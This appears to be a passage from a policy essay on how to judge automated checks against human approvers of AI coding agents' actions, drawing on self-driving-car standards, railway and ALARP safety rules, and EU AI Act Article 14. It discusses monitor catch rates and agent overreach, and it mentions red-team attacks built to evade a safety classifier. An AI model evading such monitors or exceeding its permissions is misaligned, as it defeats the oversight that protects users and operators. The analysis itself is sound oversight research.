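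The test should also measure the person and the check working together. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. How much work people must review also depends on the system. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), READY compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

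*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends measuring how reliably a company catches problems after allowing for actions that nobody monitors and for failures by the AI monitors and human reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends having reviewers record a judgement before they see the monitor's verdict, to show how the monitor affects them. The monitor has made their review worse if they catch a harmful command at first and then approve it because the monitor did.

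### A curve over review load

A catch rate measured at one review load may not hold at another, so the main result should be a curve of catch rate against load. Suppose a team's reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions at 10 requests a day, 85% at 50, 60% at 200 and 20% at 1,000, while an automated check always catches 80%. The reviewers do better than the check at 50 requests a day and worse at 200, so the company should switch somewhere between those loads, which a single average wouldn't show.

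A simple average across developers could misrepresent the team. If nine developers each answer ten requests a day and a tenth answers 1,000, the average catch rate across all ten is 83%. But the tenth developer reviews most of the actions, so the team catches only 26% of harmful actions if they are spread evenly. The company should weight the curve by the number of actions reviewed at each load.

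Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, show how to use people's ordinary work to estimate how review quality changes with volume. They analysed 2,937,312 mammogram readings in Norway by position in the batch, adjusting for the time of day, the day of the week and differences between radiologists. They adjusted for reading time only in an additional model. This makes sense because a heavy load may make people hurry and so miss more, and adjusting for reading time would then hide part of the effect.

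For approval prompts, the company should record how many requests the reviewer has already answered, how fast requests arrive and how long it has been since the reviewer's last break, since each could affect attention differently. If few reviewers normally reach the heaviest loads, estimates of review quality will be least certain there, so the company should randomly assign some reviewers test queues long enough to reach those loads.

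## How self-driving cars are judged against average and careful drivers

A self-driving car can be safer than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, but less safe than a sober driver who watches the road. Regulators therefore face much the same choice of human baseline as a company that automates its approval prompts, and they have debated it for longer. Britain has written both comparisons into law, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has compared its cars with both kinds of driver.

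### The two aims of the British Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare safety principles, which take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve them. Under the section headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), the principles aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without these vehicles.

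The careful-driver aim resembles the careful-reviewer baseline. The road-safety aim is closer to the actual-reviewer baseline, because it means comparing the vehicles with the driving they would replace, including drunk driving.

A vehicle can satisfy either aim and fail the other. Suppose careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and impaired or distracted people, who drive 5% of all miles, crash ten times as often. The average rate is then

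0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles.

An automated car with a rate of 1.2 would improve road safety if it replaced average driving, but would be less safe than a careful driver. A car with a rate of 1 would match the careful driver. But if such cars replaced all human driving and were so convenient that people travelled more than 45% further, the total number of crashes would rise.

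The Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the bodies that recommend legal reforms in England and Wales and in Scotland. They asked whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who answered agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers.

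### What "careful and competent" means in the draft

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, contains the draft principles. The Act would allow a standard above that of careful and competent drivers, but the department proposed one equivalent to it. It argued that this standard is already above the average, which includes drivers who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. It also found no agreed definition of a higher standard, and expected that requiring one would delay vehicles that might save lives.

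International rules were another reason. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. A stricter British standard would have given manufacturers another set of requirements to meet.

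The draft defines careful and competent driving by behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, behaving predictably and interacting safely with emergency services. When assessing lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

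The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave as careful drivers do, they will collectively be as safe as careful drivers, and road safety will improve. Neither conclusion is certain, because a car could pass every behavioural test and still fail in a situation the tests left out, and more travel could offset the gains from safer driving. Because many cars run the same software, an error that one careless person might make once could occur wherever those cars meet the same situation.

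The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Crash risk varies between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions accurately, and nobody knows a vehicle's crash record at the authorisation stage. British trials are also too small to produce enough data.

The last problem is worst for deaths. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. A fleet with the same true rate would have an e⁻ⁿ chance of driving n hundred million miles without a fatal crash, and that chance falls to 5% at n = 3. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers.

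Under one of the ten principles, a company that compares self-driving cars with human drivers should use human data from comparable places and circumstances. The data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A company could not show that it meets this standard just by beating a national average that includes drunk drivers.

### What respondents and the public wanted

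Before drafting the principles, the department asked for evidence on where to set the standard and received 80 responses (Department for Transport, 2026). Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low, because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths and because automated vehicles can sense more than people can and don't get distracted. Others thought it was realistic and warned that a higher standard would mean longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market.

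Some respondents objected to any comparison with people. One wondered whether anyone could identify careful and competent drivers to measure them, and another wanted a comparison with all drivers. Several industry respondents preferred to rely on the manufacturer's safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the UN rules require.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Before the workshops, 37.9% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 44.8% were unsure. Afterwards, 72.6% thought it was reasonable. Most participants considered the average driver too low a standard, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it was higher than average.

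However, the workshops presented the careful driver as a "golden standard", and participants disagreed about how many people meet it. Some thought it meant the top 5% of drivers, and one thought half of all drivers qualified. The researchers recommended defining it as the standard of only the very best drivers. Someone who supports the careful-driver standard may not support one that half of drivers could meet.

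People may also accept a safety standard for other people's self-driving cars but not want to ride in a car that meets it. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents said they would use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 56.5% if the vehicle was slightly safer than that and to about three quarters if it was much safer.

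After the workshops, 35 of the 84 participants said they would most trust independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants said they distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

### Where the standard stands

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The industry association ITS UK supported the draft statement in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. Members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. Two days later, Salisbury (2026) still described the statement as a draft in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. The Institute of the Motor Industry had complained that the statement sets no competence requirements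 for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The government expects to have the wider regulatory framework in place in the second half of 2027.

The principles have no legal force yet, but Parliament has already enacted the two aims they must serve. If Parliament approves the principles, the transport secretary will have to consider them when authorising a vehicle and to assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet each year.

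### Waymo's crash record against ordinary drivers

Waymo's best-known comparison uses its cars' crash rate in ordinary service. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

Earlier results were similar. The consultation cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Insurance claims are a useful check because they can include crashes that the police never record, but Waymo supplied data for this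 study too.

The comparison is with ordinary drivers, so it bears most directly on whether the cars make roads safer. An 82% reduction would also mean that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than careful drivers, unless careful drivers have less than 18% of the average rate. In the invented example above, careful drivers have 69% of the average rate, so Waymo's cars would have about a quarter as many crashes per mile as careful drivers.

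The crash rate for careful drivers is hard to find. Police records can show how many drivers in crashes were drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Careful drivers also can't avoid every crash, since other people run red lights, and this limits how far below the average their rate can fall.

A fair comparison also has to allow for road type, weather and time of day, because a human average may include many miles on roads or in conditions that a robotaxi avoids. A fleet's software changes too, so older versions may have driven some of the 270 million miles. American results may also not hold elsewhere. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety findings from American cities would carry over to London's complex road network.

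For fatal crashes, even 270 million miles is slightly less than the 300 million required by the earlier calculation, which assumes a fleet with no deaths. Any fatal crash would raise that requirement. The evidence about injury crashes is stronger because they are much more common.

### A simulated driver who always pays attention

Because it isn't possible to observe only careful drivers, Waymo built a software model of one, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). It models how quickly a sober person already looking at the danger would respond, and how that person would brake or swerve. No real driver is so consistently attentive. In the terms used for reviewers, NIEON has no lapses, though it still takes time to react.

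In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's cars could operate. They replaced the responding vehicle, the one that had to react to another road user's dangerous move, with a simulated Waymo car. In 16 simulations, the car entered a conflict, meaning that it had to act to avoid a collision. They then ran the same conflicts with NIEON in control.

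Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 collisions. NIEON prevented 10, made five less severe, and did not reduce the severity of the remaining one. Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so Waymo's system left less than half as much risk.

A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence. If the two drivers were equally good and their results differed in only two conflicts, both conflicts would favour Waymo a quarter of the time. The injury figures are more persuasive, because the risk was lower with Waymo's system than with NIEON in every simulated event. Still, all the conflicts came from one city, and the result depends on how well the simulation represents braking, swerving and injury.

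NIEON also starts with the speed and position the Waymo car had when the conflict began. If the car had slowed down on its way to a junction, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because a real attentive driver might have arrived faster. If the car had moved into a bad position that a careful person would have avoided, the comparison hides Waymo's mistake. Comparing the car with NIEON can therefore test how well it reacts to danger but not how well it avoids getting into danger.

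The test includes only fatal crashes between human-driven vehicles and other road users, so it excludes situations that people handle easily but an automated car might get wrong.

Waymo's newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), is meant to cover more of what a careful driver does. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology and published the research in *Nature Communications* in 2026. While NIEON focuses on when a person would react, ReD repeatedly updates its estimate of what other road users intend, allows for uncertainty about them, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or both. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to reduce surprise.

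ReD can also slow down or move over before a conflict begins. This could remove NIEON's main limitation if a test lets ReD control the car early enough. ReD doesn't need people to annotate each scenario, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios instead of 16.

A larger test would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't show that ReD is the right model of a careful driver. Waymo calls it a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", which is almost the wording of the British Act, but Waymo helped decide how that driver behaves. If the model braked slightly too late, every automated car would look better by comparison. Waymo has released research code under a non-commercial licence, which lets academics look for such errors. Its announcement doesn't include results comparing its own cars with ReD.

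### The cost of waiting

The main argument for accepting self-driving cars that are only somewhat safer than the average driver is that people die while regulators wait for better ones. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for the research institute RAND. They modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared a policy that allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with policies that waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. In most futures, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

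Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars take over a tenth of all driving as soon as the law allows. Cars that are 10% safer than the average driver are ready now, and cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Allowing the first cars now saves ten lives a year, so waiting for the better ones would mean 100 more deaths over those ten years.

The conclusion depends on whether allowing the cars early changes what happens later. Experience on the road could help developers improve their cars sooner, which would strengthen the case for starting early. But crashes could also turn the public against the technology. In the example, each year of delay in replacing the early cars with the better ones leads to 80 more deaths, so a backlash that delayed the replacement by more than 15 months would cancel the benefit of starting early.

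People who want a higher standard also object to judging by an average. With the invented crash rates, a careful driver who switches to an automated car with 1.2 crashes per million miles becomes 20% more likely to crash, even though the country becomes safer overall. Pedestrians might not benefit equally either. The British draft tries to address this by requiring that cars not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

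The Department for Transport gave the drawbacks of delay as a reason not to set the standard above the careful driver. Taken alone, the same reason would favour a standard below the careful driver, one that allows any car that beats the average. The Act rules that out by requiring the principles to aim for both standards. How much delay this causes depends on the cars. If Waymo's results hold up in Britain, the choice between average and careful drivers may make little difference to Waymo and matter mostly to companies with weaker systems.

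### What carries over to agents

The British draft's rule about fair comparisons would be just as useful for agents. A human baseline should come from people in comparable circumstances. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment worked on code that wasn't theirs, so they may not represent developers on their own projects. The Act's combination of a relative test with an absolute one could also be adapted to agents.

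Developers could also use the method behind NIEON. They could take past incidents in which an agent caused damage, show the same commands to an automated check and to careful reviewers, and count how many each would have stopped. Like NIEON, the reviewers would start from a situation they did not create, with the dangerous command already on the screen, so the test would not show whether a careful person would have given the agent narrower permissions an hour earlier.

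Crash rates per mile are harder to adapt to AI agents. A mile is a rough measure of exposure to danger, but it is the same for a human driver and a machine. An agent can do the same job with ten short commands or one long script, so its rate of harm per action can differ tenfold for the same amount of harm. Harm per task has a similar problem, since one task may be correcting a spelling mistake and another moving a customer database.

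Outcomes are also easier to count in driving than in AI oversight. An injury crash usually leaves a police report, a hospital record or an insurance claim, whether a person or software was driving. A leaked password may leave no trace for months, and a company that looks less carefully for leaks will record fewer of them. A test of reviewers therefore needs planted commands, whereas Waymo can learn a good deal from ordinary crashes.

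Driving also has an established standard of care. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. The benchmark is imprecise, and some respondents to the call for evidence pointed out that case law sets no absolute standard. But drivers have to pass a test, the Highway Code describes how they should behave, and courts have long experience of deciding when someone fell short. Developers need no licence to approve an agent's commands, and they have no equivalent of the Highway Code describing how carefully to read them.

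## What each baseline can support in a case for agent autonomy

A company that wants its coding agents to work overnight without approval prompts needs a safety argument, which is a structured, evidence-based case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument could claim that an automated check is safer than current practice, that it is as good as careful review, or that the remaining risk is acceptable in absolute terms. These claims need different evidence and justify different decisions, but the company could easily prove one and announce another because all three can sound like "the agent doesn't need a human approver".

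### Three claims

The claim that a check is safer than current practice rests on three premises: the people who now approve the agent's actions catch a known share of the harmful ones, the check catches a larger share of the same kinds of action, and the switch doesn't lead the agent to attempt many more harmful actions, or worse ones. The baseline is the actual reviewer, and it must include the commands that existing permission rules let through unseen. If the premises hold, the company can replace the approver with the check for the same users doing the same work. It can't use the claim to justify giving the agent access to a production database it could never reach before, because nobody has been reviewing actions on that database and there is no current practice to compare the check with.

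To claim that a check is as good as careful review, a company needs the careful-reviewer baseline, measured on the same actions. The check must have caught at least as many of the harmful ones, including the most severe. A small test can miss a real shortfall. If careful reviewers catch 45 of 50 harmful commands and the check catches 40, the difference could be chance, but the check could also be 20 percentage points worse. The company should decide beforehand how large a shortfall it would accept, and run a test big enough to rule out a larger one. A check that passes could replace a careful reviewer, such as an engineer who signs off every change to a hospital's records system.

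The claim of acceptable risk needs no human baseline. It relies on estimates of how many harmful actions will take effect and how much damage they will do, and on a limit set by someone with the authority to do so. It is the only one of the three claims that can justify giving an agent work that no person has done or reviewed before.

None of these claims implies the others. An agent that cleans up temporary files might pose an acceptable risk even if the check on it is worse than the current reviewer. A check on an agent that controls a chemical plant might be as good as the most careful engineer and still let through too much.

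### How much autonomy a better check can offset

The harm to expect from an agent over some period is

expected harm = actions × share harmful × (1 − catch rate) × average severity

where the severity is that of the harmful actions that get through. The catch rate is only one of four factors, and more autonomy can increase the other three. An agent that runs for longer takes more actions. If people give it harder tasks, a larger share of those actions may be harmful, and if they give it wider permissions, each mistake may do more damage.

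This example applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier, to the invented queue of 1,000 actions a day, 1% of them harmful.

| Who decides | Actions a day | Harmful attempts | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver who catches 13.6% | 1,000 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Classifier that catches 89% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.1 |
| The same classifier | 7,800 | 78 | 8.6 |
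| The same classifier | 12,000 | 120 | 13.2 |

The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116, so the classifier would let through as many as the testers did if harmful attempts rose by a factor of 910/116, or about 7.8. An increase that large is plausible, since a company that goes from one agent working eight hours a day to four working around the clock has 12 times as many agent hours. If harmful attempts grow in proportion, total harm rises by about half, even though the classifier misses a far smaller share of them than the human approver did.

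The company would also get 12 times as much work done, so the harm per task would fall by 87%. Whether that is an acceptable trade-off depends on who suffers the harm, because the company gains from the extra output but a customer whose data an agent leaks may not.

The break-even point depends heavily on how many out-of-scope actions the classifier misses and how harmful those misses are. On the ambiguous tasks that Yang and colleagues used in November, the classifier caught only 46% of out-of-scope actions. If people still caught 13.6% of those actions, the break-even point would be 1.6, and it would be lower if people did better. If the classifier's misses were twice as harmful on average as people's misses, the break-even point would fall from 7.8 to 3.9.

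The classifier has no advantage over a careful reviewer. If the reviewer catches 95% of harmful actions, a generous figure, 5% get through. The classifier lets through 11%, or 2.2 times as many. To make up the difference, the agent's harmful attempts would have to fall by more than half. A better model might achieve that, but the company would have to show it.

### GAMAB: at least as good as the existing system

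Railways have a rule for comparing a new system with an old one, called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"). Global Railway Review describes it as one of three routes in the European Union's common safety method of 2009. When a railway changes significantly, its operator can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the new system with an equivalent reference system under GAMAB, or, if it can do neither, estimate the risk explicitly.

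French law applies almost the same rule to metros and trams under the name GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "good". The rule resembles the actual-reviewer baseline in that whatever replaces the old system must be no more dangerous. But the French regulator's guide, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), attaches conditions that make the rule much stricter.

A reference system needs a good operating record, and the state's inspectors have to accept it. An approver who lets through 86% of clearly dangerous commands would be very unlikely to qualify. The required level of safety also rises as good practice improves, so a new tram has to be safer than one from decades ago.

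Designers may not count the safety benefit of passengers switching from cars to trams. Suppose existing trams cause two deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, a proposed tram would cause four, and cars cause six. The new tram would save lives if all its passengers came from cars, but it would fail the test because it is more dangerous than existing trams. STRMTG reasons that counting such shifts would inevitably lower the standard. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't defend a weak automated check by arguing that some users would otherwise have switched off every prompt.

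The French rule also bars designers from offsetting a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. An average severity allows that trade. With agents, a thousand fewer deleted files could outweigh a slightly higher chance of leaking every customer's records. A company that follows the French rule would have to treat the leak separately.

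The designers also have to identify every difference between the two systems being compared, including how people use them. For example, an agent that stops for approval every few minutes and one that runs overnight differ in how people use them as well as in their reviewer. A genuinely new design may have no suitable reference system, in which case the designers have to analyse its risk directly.

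### ALARP: as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for its inspectors. Under the test from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

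The rule covers risks at work, so it applies to coding agents mostly by analogy. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the check catches 89% of the harmful ones. About 40 harmful actions a year get through, and if each costs £500, the expected harm is £20,000 a year. A part-time reviewer who examines the riskiest actions would cost £60,000 a year and prevent three quarters of that harm, or £15,000.

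The reviewer would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the company could go without the reviewer only by arguing that a cost four times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, but expects employers to accept a greater disproportion when the risk is larger. If one of the 40 actions leaks a customer database at a cost of £1 million, the expected harm exceeds £1 million a year, and the case for the reviewer is very strong.

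This calculation does not use the 13.6% catch rate of ordinary approvers. A check could therefore be far safer than current practice and still fail the test because an easy additional measure would make it safer. Anthropic has added one such measure to auto mode by designing the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

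ALARP allows some risk, and it can justify less oversight as well as more. HSE accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows a hazard is much less dangerous than people had thought. A company with good evidence that its agents almost never attempt anything harmful could remove most approval prompts on those grounds, without any comparison to a human.

### Objections to the actual-reviewer baseline

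A fair criticism of this baseline is that it falls as human oversight gets worse. If approvers catch 60% of harmful actions when a company introduces agents, a replacement has to catch more than 60%. After two years of clicking through approvals, they may catch 15%, and a check that catches 20% would pass. By letting its reviewers deteriorate, the company would have gained permission to use a check that is worse than they were at the start.

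A company could measure the baseline early and keep it. Or it could treat the check as current practice once it is in place, so that the successor to an 89% classifier has to beat 89%. The bar then only rises, much as it does under the French rule. Neither option works for a company that never measured its reviewers when they were fresh, and most companies probably haven't. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers a break, a change of task or retraining when they miss them. The company would then notice the decline in time to fix the review. They also warn that employers could turn such monitoring into workplace surveillance.

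A related complaint is that the vendor who designed the prompts benefits when they fail, because almost any automated check looks good next to bad prompts. This incentive is a problem even if the vendor didn't plan it.

Still, withholding a better check because the vendor wrote bad prompts doesn't make the users who see those prompts any safer. The comparison supports switching those users to the check now, but it can't show that human review doesn't work, because the vendor has tested only one version of it. To show that, the vendor would have to compare the check with the best human process it could run for the same cost. It would also help if someone else chose the baseline. In France, tram builders may propose a reference system, but the state decides whether to accept it.

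People make different mistakes, but a classifier misses the same commands for everyone who uses it. Suppose 10,000 companies each meet the same dangerous command once. If each company's approver has a 13.6% chance of refusing it, about 8,640 companies suffer the damage. If the companies instead share one classifier with an 11% chance of missing the command, the average is 1,100. But that classifier might block the command at every company or at none, so the worst case is all 10,000.

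That worst case is only 16% worse than the usual result with the ordinary approvers, so the objection is weak against this baseline. It is strong against careful reviewers, because if each caught 95%, about 500 companies would suffer, and a shared blind spot would be 20 times as damaging. The averages also leave out the risk that an attacker finds a blind spot and exploits it.

Shared software is also easier to correct. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research spend two weeks building attacks that could get past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and a single update could bring that improvement to every user. However, the new version also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught, and an update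 can spread new errors just as quickly.

The remaining objection is that automation leaves nobody clearly responsible. A developer who approves a command that wipes a server is clearly to blame, but if a classifier approves it, the blame could lie with the vendor, the employer who turned the classifier on, or the user who gave a vague instruction.

But the old arrangement was clear mainly about whom to blame. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb responsibility for failures they had little power to prevent, and a developer reviewing the fiftieth prompt of the day fits the description. Besides giving overseers enough time, training and authority, they want organisations to provide access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. An organisation could set all of that up around a classifier. A catch rate doesn't determine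 who should pay for the damage, so the safety argument has to address responsibility separately, whichever baseline it uses.

### Objections to the careful-reviewer baseline

The careful reviewer baseline may not match any real reviewer, because the 95% above is an assumption and measured figures are lower. For example, Hossain and colleagues found 76% with their fullest prompts, and Braz and colleagues found 65% for a textbook security flaw. A company that demands 95% from an automated check may be asking for more than any human process has achieved.

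This is a reason to measure careful review, and the result could favour the classifier. If careful people caught 76% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment, the classifier would beat them comfortably. If a few reviewers do reach 95%, that doesn't mean everyone must. HSE warns its inspectors against treating a high standard as compulsory just because some employers have adopted it. The benchmark is recognised good practice, which HSE settles through discussion with employers, unions, suppliers and others. An employer who wants to depart from it must show that the alternative is at least as effective. Nobody has yet agreed on such a standard for approving an agent's actions.

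The more serious objection is that insisting on careful review can leave worse oversight in place. A regulator who rejected the classifier because it falls short of a 95% reviewer could be keeping approvers like Anthropic's testers, who let through nearly eight times as much as the classifier does.

This argument is hard to answer for teams whose approvers perform like those testers, but it doesn't apply where careful review already happens. If two engineers at a bank study every change to the payment system, replacing them with the classifier could more than double the harm that gets through. The argument also doesn't apply to new powers, because refusing to give an agent access to the payment system doesn't keep a bad practice going. A company can therefore switch its ordinary users to the classifier and keep the higher standard for the bank's engineers. Safety regulators already allow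 such differences. HSE, for example, accepts that bringing an old plant up to modern standards may cost too much, but may still require a partial upgrade.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent legal requirement for human oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

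"High-risk" covers safety components of regulated products, and systems used in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent that repairs an online shop usually would not be.

Providers do not yet have to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, because an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated this October.

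Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The drafters evidently didn't assume that overseers are always attentive. But the article still makes effective oversight the standard, while recognizing that the typical overseer may fall short of it. It sets no catch rate and no limit on how far short an overseer may fall.

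Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, who controls the design and the instructions, to make overseers aware of automation bias. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, which is another cause of the bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles together plausibly oblige deployers to address the bias too. They worry that providers will treat their own duty as a mere notification, and they reject that reading because the word "effectively" would be meaningless if a warning that changes nobody's behaviour were enough.

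Enforcement will be difficult because one wrong approval rarely proves that an overseer relied too much on the machine, and the correct decision may be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider promises that its hiring system will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine time stamps for signs that overseers weren't paying attention. For agents, planted commands would provide better evidence, because the correct decision is known.

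Article 14 is more specific about identifying people remotely by their biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 40% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 16% of them. The reviewers would provide much less protection if both deferred to the machine.

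None of the three claims is enough to satisfy Article 14. The article requires oversight by natural persons, so a classifier could not meet it alone, even if it beat the most careful reviewer. A provider could build one into a high-risk system as a safeguard, but people would still have to be able to monitor the system and stop it. Showing that the typical overseer performs badly is not a defence and, if anything, is evidence that the provider or deployer has failed to make oversight effective.

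### How companies invoke human review

Companies don't always make clear which kind of reviewer they mean when they describe human review. Passi and Singh recount that when OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time. This is true as a description of the controls, but as a claim about safety it assumes a careful reviewer, since a stop button prevents harm only if the user notices the problem in time.

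Anthropic's August post was more explicit, comparing auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts". This is a claim about current practice, and the experiment with paid testers is the right kind of evidence for it. The post's exception for high-stakes production changes also makes sense, because nobody has compared the classifier with careful reviewers.

The same post says that auto mode makes it practical to leave newer models running for hours on large tasks. The break-even calculation matters for these long runs, but Anthropic doesn't report how much the number of harmful attempts grows. If harmful attempts rose only as much as business users' pull requests, by about 25%, the harm that gets through would still fall by 84%, though pull requests are a poor measure of how many commands an agent runs.

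In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on three subscription plans. The published data come only from Claude Code, so they don't include people who use an agent for email or travel bookings. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach. If people using the apps blocked the same share of harmful actions, and the classifier still caught 89%, the break-even point would be under four instead of 7.8.

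Mitchell and colleagues note that two other vendors that rely on human review, Salesforce and Amazon Web Services, describe roles for people who supervise agents but not how those people tend to behave over long periods. They add that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether anyone can realistically do it.

AI developers also rely on human review inside their companies, where agents write code for the systems that train and test new models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a typical developer's safeguards from published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. In their reconstruction, people normally review agent-written code before it enters the codebase, and auditors examine a minority of the agents' monitored activity in depth.

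The analysis found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published descriptions. One open question was whether human reviewers can handle the volume of code changes. Another was whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for agents that act in seconds. Reviewers also judge changes one at a time, so they could approve a long series of changes that each look reasonable but together weaken security.

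Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have dealt with these matters privately. But an outsider who reads only that "a human reviews the code" doesn't know the review load or the catch rate, and so can't tell whether that human is more like the careful reviewer or the approver who catches 13.6%.

The published documents are also clearer about extending autonomy than about withdrawing it. They name someone who can temporarily widen an AI system's deployment before an audit, but no one who can narrow it. Any safety argument that depends on a catch rate needs someone with the authority to narrow deployment, because the catch rate can fall and harmful attempts can become more frequent after the company approves the agent.
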